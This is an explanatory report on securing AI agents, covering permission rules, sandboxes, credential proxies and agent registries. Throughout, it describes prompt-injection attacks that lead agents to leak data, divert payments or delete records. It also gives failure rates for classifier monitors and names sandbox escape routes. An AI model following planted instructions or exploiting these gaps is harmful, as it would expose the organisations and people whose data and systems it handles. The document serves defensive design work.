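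Nobody can write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the employee's request and the tool list, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent gathers information, the model proposes updates. Suppose the directory returns Alice's address and the model proposes to limit `send_email` to it. A solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, compares the calls allowed before and after the change. If the new set lies inside the old one, the change takes effect automatically. Adding an address at another company would widen the set, which requires approval from a person or from a rule the organisation has set. An attacker's text in a sales record may cause the model to propose such an addition, but the solver will still classify it as a widening.

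Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With OpenAI's gpt-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

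These results are limited evidence about the solver, because the main tests simulated a careless user by approving every widening automatically, so the solver restricted nothing. The 1.0% measures how well gpt-4o wrote rules. Rules it wrote once from the request and never updated already lowered the rate to 2.5%. With a human reviewer the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer never approves a malicious address. The practical argument for the solver is that only 6% of updates were widenings, so a person would have few decisions to make.

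Simpler rules can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allowed payments only to known payees, using 20 AgentDojo pairings of a banking task with an attack. The two models tested, both from 2026, resisted every attack even without the gateway. With it, the attack success rate stayed at zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%, because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. A fixed list of known addresses would likewise block the first report to a new partner.

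Twenty pairings with one style of attack are too few to show that recent models no longer need such rules. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, found that attacks on the same banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time against an undefended Gemma model and 44.1% against a Llama model. How much a rule helps depends on the model, and an organisation may change models more often than it revises its rules.

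### Permissions derived from the plan

MiniScope works from a plan's expected calls to the smallest set of permissions that covers them. *Incomparable Minima* describes how it chooses. It orders OAuth scopes by containment, so that permission to read and write a folder contains permission to read it. An integer program, an optimisation in which each scope is either in or out, then picks the cheapest set. In general form, with *x*ₛ = 1 if the set includes scope *s*, and *c*ₛ for the cost assigned to that scope:

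minimise Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ, so that every call in the plan has at least one chosen scope that covers it.

If reading the sales folder has a weight of 2, reading the marketing folder 3 and reading all files 4, the program grants access to the sales folder for a report that needs only sales records. If the report also needs one marketing file, the two folders have a combined weight of 5, so the program grants access to all files instead, including the payroll. Those weights would be badly chosen, but someone has to choose them. When neither of two scopes contains the other, the choice between them depends only on the weights. *Incomparable Minima* notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

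The program also takes the plan as given. If the agent plans to upload the data to the hosted service, even a perfect optimiser will find the smallest set of permissions for uploading it.

It also matters when the limit is set. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that limits an agent's authority for the whole task before the agent has seen any repository text or tool output, so text planted in a file comes too late to raise the limit. The agent can pass authority to sub-agents only within the same limit. But the limit depends on a prediction of what the task will need. If the prediction is too low, the agent must stop or someone must extend its permissions.

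### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A rule that lets the agent write to Alice does not restrict what the message contains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent may send mail, an injected prompt can get it to send sensitive data in a plausible email. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching restrictions to the data.

CaMeL is the best-known system of this kind for agents, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains its parts. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the report, it might write:

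```python
records = search_records(quarter="Q3", status="approved")
summary = ask_second_model("Summarise the sales", records)
address = find_contact("Alice")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second model reads the records and returns the summary as a value. Instructions planted in a record may distort the summary, but they cannot add a line to the program, because the planning model never reads the record.

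The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Suppose staff and Alice may read the approved records, but only the HR department may read a payroll file. A summary that draws on both may go only to people allowed to read both, which excludes Alice. Before `send_email` runs, a policy function checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and blocks the email to Alice. Progent's rules for the same task would have allowed the email because the address was correct.

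Shi and colleagues, whose own system competes with CaMeL, point out that this protection requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Someone must also label the data and decide when to relax a restriction. The report requires such a decision because it includes a summary of internal records and goes outside the company. Without a rule for releasing such summaries, the system would block the task.

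Zhou and Zhang add that a source can be trustworthy for one decision and have no authority over another. The company directory may supply Alice's address, because the employee has already named Alice. A retrieved document may contain an instruction to copy in Bob, but no document has the authority to propose a new recipient. Limiting the form of a reply doesn't help. If a source can answer only "yes" or "no" when the program checks whether the draft is ready for release, that answer still decides whether confidential data leaves the company.

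### What each mechanism depends on

Zhou and Zhang sort the mechanisms into four families, each of which works only under certain assumptions. The failures in the last column come from applying those assumptions to the report.

| Family | Examples | What must hold | How the report could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | Written rules, MiniScope's choice of scopes | The rules express what the user meant, and the system can observe the facts they refer to | The rule says "partner contacts", but the employee meant only Alice |
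| Identity and delegation | Scoped access tokens | The issuer picked the right scope, and every service reads it the same way | The access token says "send mail" |
| Action and resource enforcement | Progent | Every relevant action passes through the check, and the description of each tool is accurate | The tool for saving drafts has begun to copy them to an outside service |
| Information-flow control | CaMeL | Labels are correct and survive each handover, and the release rules are sound | Someone has stored salaries among the sales records |

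The drafts example is difficult because the tool's name and arguments stay the same, so a rule based on them still matches. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and who receives it. An organisation could compare the contracts for two versions of a tool and review any new recipient. If outsiders run a service and nobody can inspect it, the organisation would have to rely partly on the supplier's account of what it does.

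### When every call is within the rules

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission, even though the user had chosen the file. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem.

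An agent is prone to the same confusion, because anyone whose text it reads may be able to choose the target of its actions. An outsider who can't send mail from the company's servers may be able to get an agent to do it by putting a sentence in a record the agent will read. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but by default do not authorise each call, so an agent with a mail tool could write to anyone.

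Rules on arguments close much of this gap, but not all. On AgentDojo, *NOMOS* counted only three attacks in which a malicious call that changed something got past its compiled rules. In one, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy did not forbid this. The benchmark's own count also missed some harm. In banking tasks, injected instructions diverted payments to payees already on the approved list, and in nine office cases the Llama agent carried out deletions an attacker had ordered.

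The same thing could happen with the report if someone plants an instruction in a sales record to add the full customer list as an appendix. The agent is allowed to read the list, since it needs customer data to calculate totals, and it is allowed to write to Alice. Both calls comply with the rules, so the list ends up in a partner's inbox. CaMeL's tags would stop this if someone had marked the list as internal.

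They would not stop an attacker who changes a sales figure in an approved record. The agent would read the right record and write to the right person, but report a false number. Kim and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of attack, malicious data injection, because the planted material contains no instructions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only the text an agent writes, and attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, such as steering an agent towards one of several valid products.

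The rules may also still allow a call that should no longer go ahead. Alice may have left the partner firm since the employee approved the message, or the reviewer may have withdrawn approval while the message waited in a queue. If the mail server doesn't respond, the agent cannot tell whether the report went out. Ordinary software would retry with the same identifier so the server could recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead reword the message or switch to another tool, which makes the duplicate look new. Cancelling the agent's credential would block further attempts but not recall a message already on its way. Zhou and Zhang suggest recording each pending action with the approval behind it, and checking with the service what happened before retrying.

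### Asking a person

An organisation can avoid writing more rules by making the agent ask for approval before it acts. For example, an employee sees the agent's proposed message to Alice and clicks "approve" or "deny". This makes the employee part of the permission system, so the quality of the decision depends on whether they read the prompt.

NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that its users get into the habit of clicking "allow". It compares this to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one.

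Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an acceptance rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and for most of these users the rule was broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

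A controlled study by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own code may refuse more often, but this is less likely to explain the decline over a session.

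Users reject 39% of the whole plans an agent presents, against 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read the plans. For the report, this favours asking the employee once about the records, the hosted service and the recipient. Zhou and Zhang propose reusing such an approval for every call that stays within it, so that a person sees only requests that go further. Progent treats its 6% in the same way.

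Anthropic's auto mode lets another model decide instead. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no approval. For most other actions, a classifier examines the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. A fast first check is biased towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews the actions it flags. When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person.

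The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, human testers caught six. Results on Anthropic's internal data were more mixed:

| Test set | Fast pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
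| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower pass makes auto mode tolerable to use but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases. According to Anthropic, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The employee's instruction to "send the report to our partner" could be misjudged in the same way. The classifier also doesn't receive the directory's reply, so it cannot check whether the agent looked up Alice's address or made it up.

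Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no room to improve the result. Separately, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier initially missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

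Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to support making auto mode the default, which it did for individual and team plans in August. It compares auto mode with the way people actually use prompts. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards from having someone carefully review every action, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

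## How is a running agent contained?

Permission rules allow or block a tool call before it runs. Coding agents often ask to run shell commands, and a short one such as `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, can start dozens of programs that no rule covers. A sandbox limits what all of those programs can reach while they run. Zhou and Zhang point out that such confinement covers routes that a check on tool calls may miss.

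### Files and processes

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data, and the kernel can block the request. A sandbox adds rules that the kernel applies to one program and to every program it starts.

Claude Code and Codex both sandbox commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. Codex has similar limits, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If an agent misunderstands a request to clean up old files, its commands can delete the project but not tax records the developer stores outside these folders.

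Reading is less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, until someone adds a rule against it. OpenAI likewise lets administrators block Codex from reading chosen files while still allowing it to write to the project.

Some files inside the project folder need protection too. Git, the version-control program, can run scripts called hooks when a developer saves or merges changes. If an agent could write a hook, the developer might later run it outside the sandbox without knowing. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed writes to git's hooks and to its own settings files. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so the agent presumably needs approval to commit a change.

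Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do local MCP servers. A sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a password file doesn't stop the Read tool, which follows the permission rules instead. To put everything behind one boundary, an organisation has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

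File limits and network limits also depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent that follows planted instructions could send out any file it can read if its network access isn't limited, and without file limits it could alter the system to gain network access.

### What the agent shares with the host

Virtual machines, containers and sandboxes around single commands differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on.

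| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around a command | The kernel, and all files that no rule blocks | The kernel, or the sandboxing tool |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel, or the container software |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The kernel, but through an intermediary that handles most requests | Usually the intermediary, and then the host's own defences |
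| Small virtual machine | The hardware, and the software that divides it up | The software that divides up the hardware |

A container gives its programs their own view of files, processes and the network, but those programs still send their requests to the host's kernel. A serious flaw in that kernel can expose the host and every other container on it.

A user-space kernel, such as the open-source gVisor, runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles most of the container's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel, so code in the container can exploit fewer of that kernel's flaws. The extra handling slows programs, most noticeably those that open many files. HexDocs' *Secure Deployment*, a copy of Anthropic's guidance, rates gVisor's isolation "excellent" if set up correctly, with medium to high overhead, and an ordinary container's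 isolation as dependent on setup, with low overhead. These ratings are a vendor's judgements, not measurements.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel and virtual hardware. An agent that took over that kernel would still have to break through the software underneath the virtual machine. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation and recommends it where a company's policy requires separate kernels.

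Any of these boundaries also fails if someone configures it badly. An administrator who connects a virtual machine to the host's home folder has given the agent those files, whichever kernel it runs on. A strong boundary also doesn't limit network access by itself. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, runs its cloud agents in isolated virtual machines but gives them internet access unless the customer restricts it. OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in containers, with internet access off by default while the agent works. Cursor's design offers better protection against a kernel flaw, while OpenAI's default offers better protection against an agent sending source code to an outsider. For most companies, such a leak is probably the more pressing concern because it doesn't require a software flaw.

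### Which addresses the agent can reach

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives each command a network that connects to nothing. The only way out is through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the command. If the agent installs a package, this happens:

1. The installer asks the proxy to connect to registry.npmjs.org.
2. The proxy compares that name with an allowlist, which starts empty, and with a list of denied domains.
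3. If neither list contains the name, Claude Code normally asks the user. An organisation can make the proxy refuse instead.
4. The proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name. It refuses names that lead only to the developer's own machine or to the internal service from which cloud servers obtain credentials.
5. The proxy opens the connection and passes the encrypted data through.

A program that does not use the proxy cannot connect. This is the safe way to fail, but it blocks many database drivers and the remote-login program ssh. A developer who needs one of them can exempt a command from the sandbox, but that command then runs with the developer's full access. In Claude Code's mode without permission checks, the proxy allows unlisted hosts unless someone has locked the list of allowed hosts.

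Codex has one setting that turns on network access and another that turns on a proxy, which limits commands to a list of allowed domains. If network access is on but the proxy is off, commands can reach the whole internet.

An allowlist can be much broader than it looks. In Anthropic's cloud, a new environment starts with an allowlist of more than 100 entries, including GitHub and a wildcard for every address under Amazon's main cloud domain. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset of about 70 domains for Codex's cloud tasks. These lists let most projects install their dependencies without extra work. But GitHub and Amazon let anyone store files on their services, so an agent allowed to reach a company's own files there may also be able to reach an attacker's.

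The proxy usually cannot distinguish the two, because it can read the host's name but encryption hides the contents of the request. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may also be able to reach hosts outside the list, because the proxy relies on the name that the program supplies. An organisation that needs stronger protection can run its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. OpenAI offers a simpler restriction in its cloud, which allows requests that fetch data and blocks those meant to submit it. This reduces leaks but does not prevent them, because fetching a page also sends some information to the server.

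OpenAI's staff use Codex under a managed network policy. OpenAI (2026) describes a configuration that allows expected destinations such as the company's own domains, blocks a site where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Web searches return results from OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages, so an attacker can't plant text in a page and have the agent read it a minute later. The index may still contain older planted text. GitHub also restricts its Copilot cloud agent with a firewall and a recommended allowlist, because surprising behaviour or malicious instructions could cause the agent to leak code.

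### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A developer's shell often loads access keys into environment variables, which every program started from that shell inherits. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, describes how the commands an agent runs receive these keys even if the agent never looks for them. The guide's first defence is to start the agent from a clean environment. This doesn't protect passwords saved in the developer's project files, which the agent can still read.

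Kasselman and colleagues would keep credentials away from the model. An intermediary can also keep them away from the commands that the model chooses. Claude Code does this by "masking" a credential. Suppose a script needs an access token for GitHub:

1. The script reads the variable that normally holds the access token and finds a meaningless placeholder.
2. It puts the placeholder in a request to api.github.com.
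3. The proxy, outside the sandbox, checks that this credential may go to that host.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real access token and forwards the request.

If the agent prints the variable or sends it to another allowed host, the recipient gets only the placeholder. The proxy has to decrypt the request to make the replacement, which requires an experimental setting. Without that setting the login fails, but the access token doesn't leak.

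Anthropic's cloud works similarly. An administrator stores a key as a "network secret", and a proxy adds it to the request after the request has left the virtual machine. But any command in the session can read ordinary environment variables set on the same settings page.

Codex's cloud instead makes secrets available to the setup script that installs the project's dependencies, then deletes them before the agent starts. The agent can't leak a deleted key, but it also can't call a service that requires it. The setup script has full internet access, so a malicious package that it installs could presumably read the secrets and send them away.

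As with a signing key, an agent can misuse a credential without being able to read it, for example by deleting records instead of reading them. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design, SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian that holds the credential then carries out only that operation. This suits a payment or a deletion better than a bug fix, which may need hundreds of small requests.

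All these designs move the risk to the intermediary. An attacker who took over a proxy that adds keys for every agent in a company would have all the keys.

### The developer's machine and the cloud

The same coding agent can run on a developer's laptop or in a cloud environment that the vendor discards afterwards. The defaults differ a good deal:

| | Claude Code, local | Codex, local | Claude Code, Anthropic's cloud | Codex, OpenAI's cloud |
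|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sandbox for shell commands, off by default | Sandbox, on by default | New virtual machine for each session | Container |
| Network | With the sandbox on, a prompt for each new host | Off | Package servers and other listed sites | Full during setup, then off |
| Credentials | Readable unless someone blocks or masks them | Administrators can block chosen files | GitHub login and network secrets stay outside | Removed before the agent starts |

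Without a sandbox, an agent on a developer's laptop acts under the developer's identity and can access whatever her session can. NIST objects to this but expects it to continue, since local agents are convenient and many developers prefer to work locally. It suggests that these developers use a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container.

A local sandbox can replace many permission prompts. In Claude Code's "auto-allow" mode, most commands inside the sandbox run without one. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in its internal use, but doesn't say how many employees or tasks this covered, or how it counted. A large reduction is plausible, but another company's figure would depend on how often its developers' commands need something outside the sandbox. The 84% also doesn't show whether people make better decisions about the remaining prompts, although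 less consent fatigue is a reason to hope so.

Some of those remaining prompts matter more than the ones they replaced. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may offer to run it again outside the sandbox. If the developer has a standing rule that allows the command, the second attempt runs without a prompt.

An organisation can rule this out with three centrally managed settings:

```json
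{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Without the second setting, Claude Code runs commands with no sandbox when a required component is missing. The third removes the retry. Unless the organisation locks the lists, developers can still add folders and domains to them. They can also type commands into Claude Code themselves and run these outside the sandbox, as they could in any terminal. An organisation that prefers containers needs other tools, such as device management, to enforce their use, because Claude Code can run without one.

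In Anthropic's cloud, the session starts on a virtual machine with a fresh copy of the repository and common programming tools, but none of the developer's personal files. It has about four processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, so a runaway program can exhaust only those. However, the agent cannot use tools that exist only on the laptop, or use a network secret with a company service that is closed to the internet. A company can host the environment itself to avoid these limits, but then has to provide the isolation, network restrictions and git credentials. Anthropic accepts a similar compromise for code that its chat product runs in temporary gVisor containers, which can do little damage but cannot access the user's files.

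Disposable environments still preserve some data. After a few minutes without activity, Anthropic pauses the virtual machine and saves its files. It also keeps a snapshot of what the setup script installed and reuses it for about seven days. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a similar cache for Codex. For business customers, everyone who can use the environment shares this cache. If a setup script installs a bad package, later sessions will start with it already present.

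### Test and production systems

Companies usually keep production, the systems that customers rely on, separate from the systems where developers test changes. An agent's mistakes do little harm while it works on the test systems. For the separation to hold, the agent's environment should have no network route to production and no credentials that work there.

A developer's laptop may hold logins for both the test database and the production one, and one line in a configuration file may determine which is used. An agent told to empty the customer table before a test might read the wrong line and empty the production table. In a cloud session, the agent could start a database inside the virtual machine and fill it with invented customers, so the same mistake would delete only invented records. Copying real customer records into the test database would make the test more realistic, but a leak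 from it would then be as serious as one from production.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises separate environments for workloads that must not share data. This matters for Anthropic's network secrets, because each secret applies to every session in an environment, whoever started it, and lets those sessions reach the secret's hosts even if the allowlist would otherwise block them. If an administrator adds a production key to an environment that the whole company shares, every agent in it can use the key, including one that is only fixing a spelling mistake. It would be safer to create a second environment for the few tasks that need the key.

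Some agents need access to production systems, for example to investigate an outage. One of OpenAI's internal rules for Codex pre-approves three commands that inspect a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers on which a company runs its programs. The rule doesn't cover commands that change the cluster. This prevents an accidental shutdown, but logs can contain customers' data or planted instructions, so an agent with read access still needs network limits.

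### A bug fix in one repository

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair auth.ts, the login file in the earlier example, in a cloud session of Claude Code. The agent may write to one GitHub repository and download packages from registry.npmjs.org. The administrator unticks the default list of package servers and enters only that address. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, which works whatever the list contains. The session has no network secrets and no connectors to other applications.

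The platform starts a virtual machine and copies the repository into it. The agent installs the project's packages and repairs auth.ts as before. To upload the change, git sends a limited credential that works only with the GitHub proxy. The proxy checks it, replaces it with the developer's real GitHub access token and forwards the change.

Now suppose that the agent has followed a malicious comment in the test file, or has simply made a bad mistake.

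| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder on the developer's laptop | Stopped | The virtual machine has no connection to the laptop's disk |
| Send the source code to an unknown server | Stopped | The server isn't on the allowlist |
| Empty the production database | Stopped | The session has no route to it and no login |
| Read another private repository through GitHub's programming interface | Stopped | The proxy serves only repositories attached to the session |
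| Install a package that contains malicious code | Permitted | It comes from the allowed server |
| Make the login accept any password, and upload the change | Permitted | It is an ordinary change to the allowed repository |
| Copy a password from the project into a comment on GitHub | Permitted | The comment goes to the allowed code host |
| Upload the change straight to the main branch | Permitted, unless GitHub's settings forbid it | The proxy doesn't limit which branches the agent can update |

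The malicious package would run inside the same virtual machine, so it could do no more than the agent could. The altered login is worse, because a change to auth.ts eventually leaves the sandbox. If the company automatically deploys whatever reaches the main branch, the agent has changed production without having access to it.

GitHub can close this route by refusing direct changes to the main branch and requiring a colleague's review. Anthropic's current documentation says that the proxy rejects deleted branches and tags, and leaves limits on branches to GitHub's rules. An administrator who had read only Anthropic's 2025 post might not set such a rule, because the post said that the proxy let the agent upload only to the configured branch. Even with the rule, the reviewer has to notice the fault, which is easier in a three-line change than in one that restructures the whole module.

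### What the boundary assumes

The results in the table depend on correct configuration. If the administrator leaves the default list of package servers ticked, the list of servers the agent can reach has more than 100 entries instead of one. Products also behave differently when a setting is missing. Anthropic's separate sandbox program blocks the network if it finds no settings file, whereas the sandbox built into Claude Code is off until someone turns it on.

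These boundaries also depend on software without exploitable flaws. Until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a repository's settings could switch the unsandboxed retry back on after a user had switched it off. Until version 2.1.284, the proxy didn't check whether an allowed name led to an address on the developer's own machine. Anthropic fixed both flaws, but the fixes only protect people who installed the updates. Boundaries fail in practice, and agents left their test environments several times in 2026.

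A sandbox reduces the risk from a running agent but does not fully contain it. Anthropic's documentation now says the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary", although the company claimed in 2025 that sandboxing "ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Even in a flawless sandbox, an agent could misuse the channels it needs for its work. One of these is the connection to the model, which sends whatever the agent reads to the model's provider. A company that cannot let a file leave its network therefore has to keep that file away from any agent whose model runs elsewhere.

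## How does an organisation know which agents it has?

An administrator can put an agent in a sandbox or narrow its permissions only if she knows it exists. HR tells her about new employees, but agents can appear without anyone telling her. A developer can start one from a terminal, and a supplier can add one to software the company already uses. Mathew and colleagues describe how Uber employees outside engineering can build agents without writing code. An agent registry is the organisation's record of its agents. Its value depends on what each entry contains and on what happens to an agent that has no entry.

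### What an entry contains

This invented entry is for an agent like the one at OpenAI that checks employees' requests for new software.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://example.com/software-requests` | Connects the entry to access tokens and logs |
| Owner | Maria Lopez, IT service manager (deputy: Tom Reed) | Someone to answer questions and approve changes |
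| Purpose | Check requests against the approved software list and file a ticket when needed | Lets a reviewer judge whether a permission is excessive |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version; prompt version 17 and its hash | Shows whether the running agent matches the one the reviewer approved |
| Tools | Search the software list, read policies, create a ticket | Shows what the agent can attempt |
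| Permissions | Read the list and policies; write to the IT queue only | Shows which of those attempts will succeed |
| Environment | Production, Workload-7 | Shows where the agent should be running |
| Review date | Approved 3 August 2026, next review 3 February 2027 | Forces someone to look again |

Software can fill in some of these fields automatically, but not the owner or the purpose, which depend on what people have agreed. A Google tutorial shows the record that the company's registry created for a newly deployed agent. The record contains identifiers, a name, the description "agent for dj contact info", the software framework, the agent's identity, its web addresses and two dates. It doesn't include an owner, a model, a prompt version or a review date. The agent's permissions are in separate policies in Google's cloud. If this agent misbehaved, an administrator could use the record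 to find where it runs, but not who to contact about it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, requires a unique name and a type for each record, according to its *Comprehensive registry migration guide*. Records also have an open-ended metadata field, where a company could presumably add an owner and a review date, but it would have to check for itself that people fill them in.

### Catalogues and enforcing registries

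A catalogue only describes agents, and AWS's registry works mainly as a catalogue. A developer searches it for an agent that translates contracts, for example, and gets back a description. She then connects to that agent by a route that someone has configured separately, as Caylent's *Agent discovery at runtime with AWS Agent Registry* explains. This saves her from building a second translation agent, but agents work just as well without being listed.

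An enforcing registry is one that other systems check before they let an agent do anything. Uber's token service, for example, issues an access token only after checking in the registry that the agent may run in its workload. An unregistered agent gets no token, so the gateway to Uber's internal systems refuses it. Developers don't have to fill in a form, because the platform they use to build agents links each agent to its workload.

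Enforcement also helps keep the registry accurate. If someone moves an agent to a new workload and forgets to update a catalogue, nobody may notice for a year. At Uber, the agent would stop getting access tokens, and its developers would soon correct the entry. This works only for the fields that the token service checks. The owner and purpose fields can still go out of date, because an error there doesn't stop the agent from getting tokens.

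Google connects its registry to a gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway by default blocks an agent's calls to any remote agent, tool or MCP server that isn't in the registry, though an administrator can choose to allow unregistered tools and MCP servers. The gateway also checks whether the agent has permission to call a registered destination. Google's tutorial starts in a dry-run mode, in which the gateway records the requests it would have refused but lets them through.

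Permissions can also be so broad that the only real check on an agent's call is whether the destination is registered. To keep its example short, the tutorial lets every agent on the project's main agent platform call every registered destination. A company that copied this policy would block unregistered tools but give its payroll and marketing agents the same access to registered ones.

An enforcing registry gives a fairly narrow guarantee. At Uber, a valid access token means that somebody declared the agent and that it is running where they declared it. There may be other agents, since a coding agent that uses a developer's own login doesn't need the token service. The check also doesn't cover what an agent does, so a registered agent can still follow instructions planted in text it reads.

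Anyone who can edit an enforcing registry can let a new agent in, so write access needs protection. AWS has separate permissions for submitting a record and changing its status, so a company can stop people from approving their own agents. It also has a setting that approves every submission automatically, which AWS's *Registry key capabilities* suggests for development environments that don't need manual review.

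### From request to retirement

Suppose Maria Lopez wants the software-request agent. She writes down its purpose, the data it will read and the tools it needs. A security reviewer removes her request for permission to install software because the agent's purpose doesn't require it. The deployment system then creates the entry and the agent's identity together. In AWS's registry, the record would go from "draft" to "pending approval" and then to "approved" or "rejected", and developers could find it only after approval.

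The approval applies to the agent as it was on that day. Two months later, Lopez's team switches to a newer model and adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to treat renewals of existing software as approved. The agent's name, tools and permissions stay the same, but it now lets through a renewal for a product that the security team banned after the company first bought it. The registry still lists the agent as approved, although the reviewer never considered this behaviour. Atlan sells a product to address this problem, but its *What is AWS Agent Registry* rightly points out that approval confirms that someone looked at a resource, "not that it's still correct".

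The deployment system could catch such a change by comparing the model version and the hash of the prompt with the entry, and refusing to start the agent if either differs. This requires an exact model version, because a provider may update the model behind a general name. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* describe a similar approach to agents' skills, in which revisions can't be altered after they are created, so an approval can refer to one fixed text. A hash still doesn't cover everything that affects an agent's behaviour. For example, the agent's answers depend on the list of approved software, which may change every day.

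Requiring a full review for every minor edit to the prompt would probably lead reviewers to approve changes carelessly, as people do when they get frequent permission prompts. A more workable rule is to repeat the review when the model, tools or permissions change, and to run a set of test requests after smaller edits to the prompt. These tests can still miss a harmful edit. They would catch the new line about renewals, for example, only if they included a request to renew banned software.

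Then Lopez resigns. If the agent had been using her login, it would have stopped when IT closed her account, and people waiting for software would have complained. Because it has its own identity, it keeps running. This is one of the reasons for giving it one, but now nobody is responsible for it. An agent with no current owner is called an orphaned agent. It keeps its permissions and continues to spend money, and its warnings go to a closed mailbox. If it starts to reject half of all requests, nobody may know whether this is a fault or a new policy.

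Service accounts have the same problem, and a company can deal with both by connecting the registry to HR's records. When Lopez resigns, the system lists every agent she owns, and her manager must name a new owner for each before she leaves. If nobody accepts an agent within, say, 30 days, the system suspends it. The same should happen when she moves to another department, which is easier to miss because her account stays open. Some companies may prefer to name a team as the owner, since teams outlast their members, but then each member can assume that somebody else is watching the agent, so the invented entry names a person and a deputy.

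To retire an agent, the administrator has to stop its scheduled runs, cancel its credentials, remove its permissions and allow for access tokens that haven't yet expired, as well as update the registry. Marking a record as "deprecated" in AWS's registry hides it from developers' searches. AWS describes this as removal from discovery, so an application already connected to the agent can presumably keep using it. With Google, deleting an agent from the main agent platform also updates the registry. In either case, the organisation should keep a copy of the old entry, because an investigator may find the agent's name in last year's logs and need to know who owned it.

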